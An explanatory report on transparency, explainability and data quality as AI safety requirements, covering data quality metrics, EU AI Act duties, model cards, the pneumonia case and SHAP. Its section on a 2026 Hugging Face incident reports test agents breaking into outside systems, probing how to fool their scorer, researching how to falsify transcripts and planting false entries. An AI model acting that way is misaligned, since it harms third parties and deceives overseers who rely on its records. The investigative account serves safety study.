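# Transparency, Explainability and Data Quality in AI Safety, and the Trade-offs Between Them

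## What transparency, explainability and data quality mean

Lawmakers, standards bodies and AI developers ask for transparency, explainability and data quality to make AI systems safer. Transparency is the availability of information about an AI system's purpose, data, design, tests, limits and use. Explainability is the degree to which someone can say, accurately and clearly, why the system produced a given output. Data quality is how well data suit a stated use, which depends on whether they are correct, complete, representative, up to date and of known origin. A system can have any one of these properties and lack another, although people often treat transparency and explainability as synonyms and assume that data quality comes with them.

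### Models, training and language models

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It turns an input into an output, such as a patient's record into an estimated risk of death. Developers set the weights by training the model. In supervised learning, which is used for most predictive models, they gather examples for which they already have the right answer, called the label, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model's outputs are close to the labels. When the thing that matters is hard to measure, developers train on a proxy label, a measurable substitute, such as the cost of a patient's care in place of how ill the patient is.

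Test data are examples that developers keep out of training and use afterwards to measure how well the model does on new cases. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) points out that developers usually split one pool of examples at random into training and test data, so the test only measures performance on similar examples. If the pool contains a shortcut, meaning a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but fails once conditions change, the shortcut will appear in the test data too, and a model that relies on it will still pass.

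A large language model learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next token, roughly a word or piece of a word. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. Many newer models are reasoning models, which write out intermediate text, called the chain of thought, while working towards an answer. The chain of thought reads like an explanation and may sometimes be one, but nothing guarantees that it matches what caused the answer. Researchers therefore also speak of monitorability, which is how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour from what they can see, such as the chain of thought.

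### Safety and security

In this report, safety means preventing harm from a system's own failures. *The Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a training text on European data protection law, distinguishes safety, which covers harm that involves no attacker, from security, which covers malicious interference. If a programmer builds a medical system on an outdated software library and some patients get the wrong treatment, that is a safety failure. The same harm would be a security failure if an outsider caused it by slipping corrupted records into the training data, an attack known as data poisoning.

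A system can fail in this sense without malfunctioning. The same text describes a hypothetical hospital triage system that works exactly as its designers intended but still gives patients from poorer neighbourhoods lower priority, because the historical records reflect unequal access to care.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines safety differently in its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) adopts an existing definition, in which a safe system does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. This definition doesn't mention attackers, so an attack that injures someone is a safety matter too, and safety and security overlap more than the textbook distinction suggests.

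### Transparency and explainability

The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability* distinguishes two everyday senses of "transparency". A pane of glass is transparent because one can see through it, while a situation is transparent when it is "open to inspection and free from secrets". Policy documents mostly use the second sense and computer scientists the first, which causes a good deal of confusion.

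NIST's framework, which belongs with the policy documents, defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, whether or not they know they are doing so. That information ranges from design decisions and training data to who decided to deploy the system and when. The framework distinguishes explainability, a representation of the mechanisms behind a system's operation, from interpretability, the meaning of its output given the system's purpose. In short, according to the framework, transparency can answer "what happened", explainability "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability "why" it did so and what that means to the user.

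When a bank refuses a loan, what happened (transparency) is that a scoring model, using data about the applicant, returned a score below the bank's cut-off. How it happened (explainability) is that the applicant's debt ratio lowered the score by a certain number of points. Why it happened, in NIST's sense (interpretability), is that the applicant already owes a lot for someone seeking this kind of loan. The last two answers are hard to distinguish, and NIST's wording has changed. In a draft taxonomy of AI risk, NIST (2021) treated all three properties as matters of perception: whether the output is sufficient to evaluate compliance (transparency), whether people can easily understand the model's operations (explainability), and whether they can use the output to make a meaningful decision (interpretability). Two years later, it treated transparency as a matter of what information is available.

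The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states whose AI principles many governments have adopted, does without the third term. In the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, transparency begins with telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, and goes on to helping them understand how developers build and train it and how it operates. Explainability means enabling the people whom an outcome affects to understand how the system arrived at it, so that they can challenge it. The principle asks for this only "where feasible and useful", and its rationale concedes that explainability may cost accuracy, privacy or security. (Where goals do compete in this way, the best available options form a Pareto frontier, the set on which no goal can improve without another getting worse.)

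For most purposes the OECD's merger seems the better choice, since a person who asks for an explanation usually wants both the how and the why. The definition of explainability at the head of this section covers both. It also requires an explanation to be true and understandable, and an explanation can meet one requirement without the other. For example, nobody can understand a truthful printout of every weight in a model, and an easily understood account of a decision may be false.

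The computer scientist Lipton wrote his paper because researchers kept calling models "interpretable" without saying what they meant. He uses "transparent" to describe a model that is the opposite of a black box, and he divides transparency into three kinds.

- Simulatability concerns the whole model. A person can take the input and the weights and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the prediction.
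- Decomposability concerns the parts. Each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when one branch of a decision tree reads "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150".
- Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, one can prove that training will settle on a unique solution. Lipton found no such assurance for deep neural networks, the large layered models behind most current AI.

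A widely used survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), treats simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency as nested, so that a model with the first property also has the other two. That does not seem to follow from the definitions. A person can work out a weighted sum of three features by hand in a minute, which makes the model simulatable, but if the features are labelled only x17, x40 and x233, the模型 is not decomposable because the person can't tell what its parts mean. Even a decomposable model can be misread. In Lipton's example, a linear model that predicts flu can give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether it also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone who sees only a positive weight could conclude that vaccines cause flu.

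All of this falls under explainability as NIST and the OECD use the term. A model with the properties Lipton describes is usually called intrinsically interpretable, meaning that it is simple enough for a person to follow its actual computation, as with a short scoring list. Lipton argues that no family of models qualifies automatically, because a linear model with thousands of inputs or a very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by his three levels and describes interpretability as ill-defined.

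His other category is the post-hoc explanation, an account of an output that a separate method produces afterwards. For example, a diagnostic system might justify calling a tumour malignant by showing the doctor earlier tumours that the model represents as similar. Post-hoc explanations let developers keep an opaque model without losing accuracy, but they may not match the model's real computation. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually caused the output. Lipton notes that human explanations are also post-hoc, since people may decide by one process and explain themselves by another. He worries that developers who tune explanations to satisfy an audience may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones.

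### The dimensions of data quality

Standards bodies have broken data quality down much further than transparency or explainability. The main international standard is ISO/IEC 5259-2, Part 2 of *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024). It lists 23 characteristics. Fourteen, including accuracy, completeness, consistency, credibility and currentness (being up to date), come from an older standard for data in general. The nine new ones are auditability, balance, diversity, effectiveness, identifiability, relevance, representativeness, similarity and timeliness.

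*Data and Dataset Quality for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Natale, 2024) explains that the additions were made because the older standard dealt with individual data, whereas machine learning depends on whole datasets. The difference matters for safety because every record in a hospital's files may be correct while the files as a whole leave out most of the patients on whom doctors will use the model. A dataset can therefore be representative only relative to a target population, which ISO/IEC defines as the population about which the project is to draw inferences.

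ETSI, a European standards body, has gone furthest in making such terms measurable. *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (ETSI, 2026) defines 18 metrics, each with a formula or scoring method: completeness, reliability, redundancy, accuracy, timeliness, consistency, integrity, uniqueness, precision, availability, coverage, lineage, anonymity, label quality, traceability, confidentiality, measurement bias and representation bias. This technical report is not binding, but it recommends that ETSI turn the definitions into a formal specification. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) sorts the metrics into four groups: the basics, usability, fairness and privacy. The table gives half of the metrics, with ETSI's worked examples.

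| Metric | How to compute it | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | values present ÷ values expected | 22 of 25 pump readings: 88% |
| Accuracy | values that match the truth ÷ values checked | 6 of 10 product weights: 60% |
| Timeliness | records that arrive within the time limit ÷ all records | 3 of 5 bank transactions: 60% |
| Coverage | categories present ÷ categories in the target | 8 of 10 sales regions: 80% |
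| Lineage | key data items with a fully documented history ÷ all key items | 95 of 100 items: 95% |
| Label quality | labels that match an expert's ÷ labels checked | 7 of 10 labels for self-driving cars: 70% |
| Measurement bias | average of (observed value − true value) | air sensors read 0.62 µg/m³ too low |
| Representation bias | rate of good outcomes in the protected group ÷ rate in the reference group | 56% ÷ 80% = 0.70 (below 0.8 suggests bias) |
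| Anonymity | risk = 1 ÷ k, where k is the size of the smallest group of people who share the same identifying details | k = 2: a 50% risk |

The anonymity metric applies to the dataset. Differential privacy is a stricter idea that mathematically limits how much one person's data can change what a trained model reveals.

Some of the eighteen metrics overlap. Uniqueness is 100% minus redundancy, and lineage and traceability both count the key items with a documented history. A more serious limit, which ETSI acknowledges, is that an assessor often cannot calculate a score from the dataset alone. Checking the accuracy of the incomes in a census file, for example, would require something like tax records, which public datasets rarely include. The scores also depend on what the data is for, since someone has to decide which values the task requires, how late the data can be and which population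 it should cover.

### Three hard cases

If a developer publishes all the weights of a large neural network, anyone can copy the model, run it and probe it, so in one respect it is very open. But the model is not simulatable, because a person could not work through its computation in a reasonable time. Producing a single token takes roughly one multiplication per weight, so with a billion weights, a person doing one multiplication a second would need more than thirty years. Nor is it decomposable, since the individual weights have no plain meaning, and the person would not understand the model even after finishing the calculation. Explainability is still a matter of degree, because post-hoc methods may recover a partial explanation. Lipton even gives deep networks an advantage for such methods, because the representations they learn lend themselves to visualisation and clustering.

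The download may also provide little transparency. Weights come without the training data, test results or intended uses, all of which NIST's definition covers. The OECD says that transparency does not in general extend to source code or proprietary datasets, partly because they may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome. Weights seem too technical as well, at least for a patient or a loan applicant. They would be more useful to a security researcher, and NIST allows for this difference by tying meaningful transparency to the recipient's role and knowledge.

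A lender might decide on loans with a ten-line scoring rule and keep the rule secret. Its staff can work out any score by hand and give the exact reason for each refusal, but the applicant learns only the result. *The Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes technical from legal sources of opacity. Here the obstacle is entirely legal or commercial, whereas with the downloadable network it was entirely technical. Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression, a form of weighted sum, and cites interpretability as a reason, but a company can use such a formula without publishing it.

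The secret rule also shows that explainability depends on who is asking. Someone can explain each score, so the system is explainable, but the applicant gets the explanation only if the lender chooses to give it or a law requires it. The OECD principle allows a compromise in which the lender keeps the rule secret but tells the applicant the main factors behind the refusal, in enough detail to contest it. The applicant must then trust that the lender has named the actual factors.

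The last case is a dataset that is fully documented but badly skewed. A close real example is UCI Adult, an extract from the 1994 US census that researchers have long used to train models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its source and 14 variables are public, although ETSI, which tested the metrics on it, did not score its documentation. The data look excellent on several basic measures, with 99.1% completeness, 99.93% uniqueness and 100% consistency. But only 10,771 of the 32,561 records, about a third, describe women. The high-income label applies to 30.6% of the men and 10.9% of the women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.36, and anything below 0.8 counts as a warning.

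Two of the perfect scores in this trial deserve suspicion. Coverage was 100% because all five of the census's racial categories appear in the file, but one record per category would have been enough. Label quality was 100% because ETSI checked the 153 people with capital gains above $50,000 and found them all in the high-income class. These people make up less than half a percent of the records, and their labels are the easiest to get right.

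The ratio of 0.36 may reflect a faulty sample, or it may show fairly accurately how much less American women earned in 1994. A historian of wages would want the gap left in, but a bank that trained a model on the same data to judge today's applicants would carry the gap into its decisions. The data are bad for that use even if every row is accurate. The documentation does not show which use is intended or correct the data, but it does let an outsider see the problem. ETSI could calculate the ratio only because the records were public and included each person's sex.

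## Why transparency is treated as a safety requirement

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, treats missing information about a system as a hazard in itself. When lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, they listed "a lack of transparency" among the risks inherent to AI systems, alongside bias and vulnerability to attack. The list is in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the AI Omnibus. Taken literally, this is a little odd, since a car's brakes work equally well whether or not anyone has read the manual. Information prevents harm only when somebody uses it, so the safety argument for transparency depends on what other people do:

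1. Testing cannot reveal every way in which a system will fail.
2. People outside the development team, including investigators, therefore need information to find the remaining failures, trace their causes and repair them.
3. Disclosure gives them that information.
4. They can act on it.

The claims about testing and what investigators need are well supported. There is much less evidence that developers disclose the right things, or that disclosure leads anyone to act.

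### What testing misses

Suppose a developer runs *n* test cases and sees no failures. If each case fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Passing all 10,000 of 10,000 cases is therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a system that answers a million requests a day would fail on about 300 of them.

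Even this assumes that the test cases are a random sample of real use. They rarely are, so a model that relies on a shortcut can pass the tests. The problem is worse for a general-purpose language model, because nobody can sample uses that people haven't thought of yet.

### How investigators used the records of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the researchers worked.

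They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another on an improvised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and unedited chain of thought. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

The chain of thought mattered because a log of actions can record that an agent opened a file without showing why. In late July, after Hugging Face had published its post-mortem, Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR's team, which had read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The two accounts call for different fixes, since hiding the answers better would do little to stop an agent that is trying to fool the scorer.

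The team also found that the agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had solved each task in the intended way, though OpenAI had set up no such check. Many of the agents researched how to falsify the transcripts. The team could establish that the agents were mistaken only by combining their written reasoning with OpenAI's knowledge of its own test. The team could also check that reasoning against the agents' actions and their messages to one another.

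Partial access would have produced a worse report. At first the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After the team pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, selected by whether the agent had used the main message board. The team then looked for the transcripts behind 100 randomly chosen messages and estimated that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. The team learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a project stage, was part of an agent's name.

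About 7% of the transcripts also contained false entries that agents had planted as small experiments. Most transcripts were so long that the team gave much of the reading to AI agents, which the team describes as often unreliable. The method also requires models to produce reasoning that people can read, and future models may not do so.

The inquiry is therefore good evidence that investigators need detailed records, but weaker evidence that those records should be published. The team worked from confidential material, and OpenAI allowed at most thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning in the public report. The team did not address how to correct the behaviour, because OpenAI's safeguards, the training that produced the behaviour and the planned fixes were out of scope.

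### Model cards, datasheets and system cards

Most disclosure happens before anything has gone wrong, through documents that developers publish with a dataset, model or product. Researchers have proposed standard forms for these documents.

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, borrowing the idea from the electronics industry, where components come with a sheet of their operating characteristics. A dataset's creators answer questions in the datasheet about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, what it is suitable for, how it is distributed and who maintains it.

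A model card is a short document that describes a trained model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. It gives the model's version and owner, its intended uses and the uses it is unsuited to, its training and test data, its ethical risks and its known limits. The most useful requirement for safety is that developers report test results separately for different groups and conditions, because an average accuracy of 95% can hide an accuracy of 70% for a group that makes up a tenth of the test cases.

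A buyer of the biased hospital triage system could learn from a datasheet that the records reflect unequal access to care, and from a model card that the system gives lower priority to poorer neighbourhoods. But the model card would show this only if the developer had thought to break the results down by neighbourhood, so such documents, much like testing, are limited by their author's foresight.

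System cards describe a whole product, including filters and other safeguards around the model. Developers of large language models publish them at release. The cards can run to hundreds of pages and typically cover how the developer trained the model, what it can do, how it performed in tests for dangerous abilities such as helping with weapons or hacking, what outside testers found, which safeguards were added and why the developer judged the release acceptable. System cards have no fixed template, so the developer chooses which tests to report and in how much detail.

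### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act turns some of this into law. Its heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, which come in two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Annex I covers products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. In the table, a provider is the company that develops a system or model and a deployer is an organisation that uses it.

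| Article | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 10, data | Providers of high-risk systems must use relevant, sufficiently representative data, as free of errors and as complete as possible for the intended purpose | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 13, information for deployers | Providers of high-risk systems must supply instructions covering purpose, accuracy, limits, known risks and human oversight | Same dates as Article 10 |
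| 86, explanation of decisions | Deployers must explain the system's role, and the main elements of the decision, to a person whom a decision based on most kinds of Annex III system significantly harms | 2 August 2026 |
| 53, training-data summaries | Providers of general-purpose models must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |

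Articles 10 and 13 were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but this year the Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Many systems will be exempt even after the new dates. If a provider lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

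Providers of models marketed before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to meet the training-data duty, according to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. Article 113 of the Act, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, also delayed the article on fines for these providers until August 2026, a year after the duty began.

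The right to an explanation, in Article 86, is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, and the law firm Steptoe notes that the Omnibus doesn't change the dates of duties it doesn't address. Article 86 has therefore applied since August 2026. But it covers decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. Deployers could argue that they don't have to explain decisions based on these systems until then.

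Of the four articles, only Article 53 requires publication. Article 13 informs the buyer, Article 86 informs one affected person, and Article 10 sets a standard for the data without requiring the provider to show the data to the public. Nor is safety the main purpose of the public summary. The Act's preamble says that it should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to enforce their rights. (Article 50, which among other things requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, has applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Reed Smith explains.)

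### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) measures what developers tell the public about their flagship models. The index, which began at Stanford, has 100 indicators worth one point each: 34 on the data, computing power, labour and other resources that go into a model, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on its use and effects. The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. It asked companies to report on their own practices, gathered the information itself for the six scored companies that had not done so, and then gave companies a chance to clarify.

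The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, a record for the index, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The team suggests that the big companies want to avoid a low ranking but have little to gain from a high one.

The average had been 58 in 2024, and the team describes the change as a decline in transparency. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2025 edition has new indicators and includes companies the index had never scored before. Some evidence does point to real backsliding. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but withheld all three in 2025. Disclosure has plausibly fallen, but the 17-point drop probably doesn't measure by how much.

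Which information is missing matters more for safety. Companies disclosed the least about training data, computing power, how people use the models and the effects of that use. No company adequately explained how much its training data overlap with its test questions, so readers of a system card can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers. Releasing model weights didn't ensure transparency either. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all let people download their flagship models, but their transparency scores averaged only 30.

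The index measures whether information is public and, partly, how much effort a company puts into the exercise. It doesn't test whether the models are safe, so IBM's score of 95 isn't evidence that its models do less harm than Anthropic's.

Legal duties may not produce better disclosure than voluntary reports. California's Training Data Transparency Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data under twelve headings, including the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned them, and whether they contain personal or copyrighted material. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) calls early compliance broad and vague at best. He cites OpenAI's filing, which lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data.

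Most readers could have guessed that list. Nobody could calculate any of ETSI's data quality metrics from it, and a copyright holder could not learn whether a particular book was in the data. Companies have reasons to be vague, since copyright holders are suing AI developers, and xAI has challenged the California law in court. But a vague filing may also be all that the law requires, because it asks for a high-level summary.

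### Whether anyone can act on what developers disclose

Orr's main objection would apply even to a detailed filing. A list of a dataset's contents doesn't include the reasons for choosing them, and he argues that people can't contest a choice whose reasons they don't know. Developers build datasets through improvised decisions and then document them as if they had followed an orderly plan, which hides the points where they could have chosen differently. He gives the example of web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. Outsiders don't know how the big developers' crawlers prioritise pages, though research on crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites.

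This seems right about repair but too broad as a claim about accountability, because a dataset's contents are often enough to reveal a problem. ETSI found the gap between men and women in the UCI Adult data from the records alone, without knowing why anyone had chosen those people or variables. Someone with a detailed breakdown of a crawled dataset could notice that it contained too little Swahili and warn people not to rely on the model in that language. They would need to know how the crawler worked only to fix the problem at its source. A datasheet does ask for the reasons behind a dataset, but the developer still writes the answers afterwards.

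In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford objected more broadly that the ideal of transparency rests on the mistaken assumption that seeing inside a system is enough to understand and govern it. People often learn how a complicated system behaves by interacting with it, and disclosing a lot of material can hide the part that matters. They added that disclosure achieves little if nobody has the power to hold the discloser accountable for what it reveals. They wanted critics to examine how people, institutions and code work together, as well as the code itself.

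The Hugging Face inquiry supports them to a surprising degree. Three specialists who had the raw records misread the name of a central agent until their third visit. They corrected their account by asking OpenAI's staff questions, requesting more data and running experiments, none of which a member of the public could do with a published file.

OpenAI's conduct before the incident is harder to reconcile with the argument for transparency. According to METR, OpenAI has said that its agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training from May, about two months before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, from the company's technical report, that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments. OpenAI had more information than any outsider could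 have had, and full power to intervene. It now plans more monitoring of chains of thought and a centralised process for responding to incidents, so it seems to have concluded that it needed better ways to notice and use the information it had.

Defenders of transparency can reply that this is why outsiders should have access. A developer with a release schedule has more reasons to explain away a warning than an independent evaluator does. That is plausible, though nobody can know whether an outsider shown the same signs in May would have understood them.

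The more general reply is that disclosure doesn't have to work through the public. Few patients can read a hospital's accounts, but an auditor can read them on the patients' behalf. For AI, this means giving evaluators and auditors confidential access to records, staff and the system itself. In a June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) says deep access allowed it to state an upper limit on risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. METR is judging its own work, but its account fits the Hugging Face inquiry, where each extension of access improved the findings.

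According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry, which could take weeks or months, should also examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes.

Access by invitation reduces investigators' independence. OpenAI set the period that METR's team could examine and could remove non-public information from the team's report. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the records. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that some of its judgement calls considered the risk that companies would stop inviting investigators.

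The Omnibus lets the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, order companies to give access to their AI systems, explain them, and keep relevant records. The Office can also appoint independent experts and auditors, and fine companies that supply misleading information. The power to demand explanations partly addresses Orr's concern, and the power to compel and punish companies partly addresses Ananny and Crawford's.

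These powers cover only some AI systems, mainly those developed by the same company or group as their underlying general-purpose model, and those built into very large online platforms and search engines. They may not cover an incident like the one in July, which began in an internal test and mainly involved an unreleased model. The Act exempts systems and models developed solely for scientific research, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, and generally exempts testing before a product reaches the market. If those exemptions apply, European investigators would still need the developer's consent to examine the test's records.

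## Why explainability is treated as a safety requirement

An investigator with full access to a system may still be unable to say why it produced an output. Whether that is a safety problem depends on the system. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) accept that software can sort letters by postal code or steer aircraft away from collisions without explaining anything. They argue that explanation is unnecessary if mistakes have no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem and validated the system thoroughly enough in real use to trust it despite its imperfections.

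"Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" argues that explanation becomes necessary when people cannot completely specify what they want from a system, a problem it calls incompleteness. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and allow for it, but they can't do the same for a danger nobody has thought of. Nor can they list every situation in which a complex system might fail, or every kind of unfairness a lender should avoid. Sometimes the specified goal is only a proxy, as when a clinical system aims to control cholesterol but ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment.

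A test can only measure whether a system meets its written goal. A person who sees the reasons behind an output can compare them with everything else they know, including things they never thought to test for. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that explanations are one way among several to make gaps in the written goal visible.

### The pneumonia case

The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project that tested whether machine learning could predict a pneumonia patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project.

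Accuracy here means AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one of the project's datasets, neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On another, the networks led by only about 0.02.

The team was also training a less accurate model made up of readable rules. This model learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia, as a team member recounts in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The team asked the doctors, who said the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma so dangerous in pneumonia patients that hospitals usually admitted asthmatics at once, often straight to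 intensive care. Asthmatics also tend to seek care sooner (Caruana, 2017). They got such good treatment that they died less often than other patients.

The rule described the data correctly, but a hospital that used it to decide admissions might have sent asthmatics home without the intensive care that had kept earlier asthmatic patients alive. Ordinary testing would not have caught the problem, because the asthmatics in the test data had received the same care, and a model scored better by predicting that they would survive.

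The team assumed, but never demonstrated, that the neural networks had also learned the pattern. It knew several ways to remove the pattern, such as retraining a network without asthmatic patients, but it rejected the networks because it couldn't tell what else needed removing. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could see the negative weight on asthma and change it.

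Caruana and colleagues later returned to the second dataset, which has 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, to compare several newer models with logistic regression.

| Model | Can a person read it? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | No | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (a sum of many small models) | No | 0.849 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.854 |
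| Additive model with pairs of facts | Yes | 0.858 |

The most accurate model in the table is also readable, but the table doesn't show that doctors could have had a readable model as accurate as the neural network they rejected. It includes no neural networks, and those of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression on this dataset by slightly more than the best additive model did.

The additive model also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. This supports the team's fear of undiscovered patterns. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was again the cause.

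This case is only one example, and the harm was hypothetical because no neural network ever decided an admission. The warning came from a separate, readable model trained on the same data, so the case doesn't show that anyone could have gotten a useful explanation from the network itself.

### Intrinsically interpretable models

The most direct way to explain a model is to build one that people can read. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, discusses several types. A decision tree asks a series of questions, each depending on the last answer. A scoring system adds up points for a few facts. An additive model, like the one in the pneumonia study, uses a curve for each fact in place of fixed points:

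ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₘ(*x*ₘ)

Here *p* is the predicted probability of death, β₀ is a baseline, and *x*₁ to *x*ₘ are the facts about the patient. The left-hand side, called the log-odds, is another way of expressing a probability. The training algorithm learns each curve *f* from the data, and a doctor can look at it on a graph. (Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.)

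A baseline risk of about 10% corresponds to log-odds of −2.2. In the pneumonia model, being 86 years old adds 0.35 and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If nothing else about the patient changes the risk, the total is −0.85, or a probability of about 30%. These steps are the model's actual calculation, and a reader can see all of them.

The more accurate version adds terms for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of facts, and a doctor can view each term as a heat map. One of them shows that cancer raises the risk most in the youngest patients.

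An expert can correct the asthma problem by setting the asthma curve to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk, but the expert first has to recognise the error. The curves can also mislead, just as the vaccination weight does in Lipton's flu example, because they too depend on which other facts the model is given.

A model's size also limits how well people can check it. Caruana and colleagues built an additive model with more than 4,000 terms to predict whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Nobody is likely to check all of those terms, but a doctor can sort them by their effect on one patient. For a patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the largest effect came from having 40 earlier hospital stays, and the second largest from having 19 stays in the past year.

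### Feature attribution

If a model is too complicated to read, a post-hoc method can divide its prediction among its input features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used method of this kind. It relies on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a group's joint gains among its players.

Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of death when given no information about a patient, 18% when given only the patient's age, 7% when given only the fact that the patient has asthma, and 13% when given both. How much each fact contributes depends on which one is added first, so the method averages each fact's contribution over both orders.

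| Order | Age contributes | Asthma contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Age first, then asthma | 18 − 10 = +8 | 13 − 18 = −5 |
| Asthma first, then age | 13 − 7 = +6 | 7 − 10 = −3 |
| Average | +7 | −4 |

The two averages add up to +3, exactly the difference between the starting prediction of 10 and the final prediction of 13. For *n* features, the contribution of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

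The sum runs over every set S of the other features. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's prediction from only those features. The last bracket is the change in the prediction when feature *i* is added to S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. With two features, each share is one half, which gives the simple averages in the table.

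Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one number per feature, only Shapley values have three properties: the contributions add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature has a larger effect. But the proof takes as given v(S), the model's prediction when only the features in S are known, and this prediction depends on how the unknown features are handled.

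Most models need a value for every input, so SHAP averages the model's predictions over the values that the unknown features might have, given the known ones. This is hard to calculate, so software often treats the features as independent. It may then run the model on patients who don't exist, such as a pregnant 80-year-old, and those predictions affect the result.

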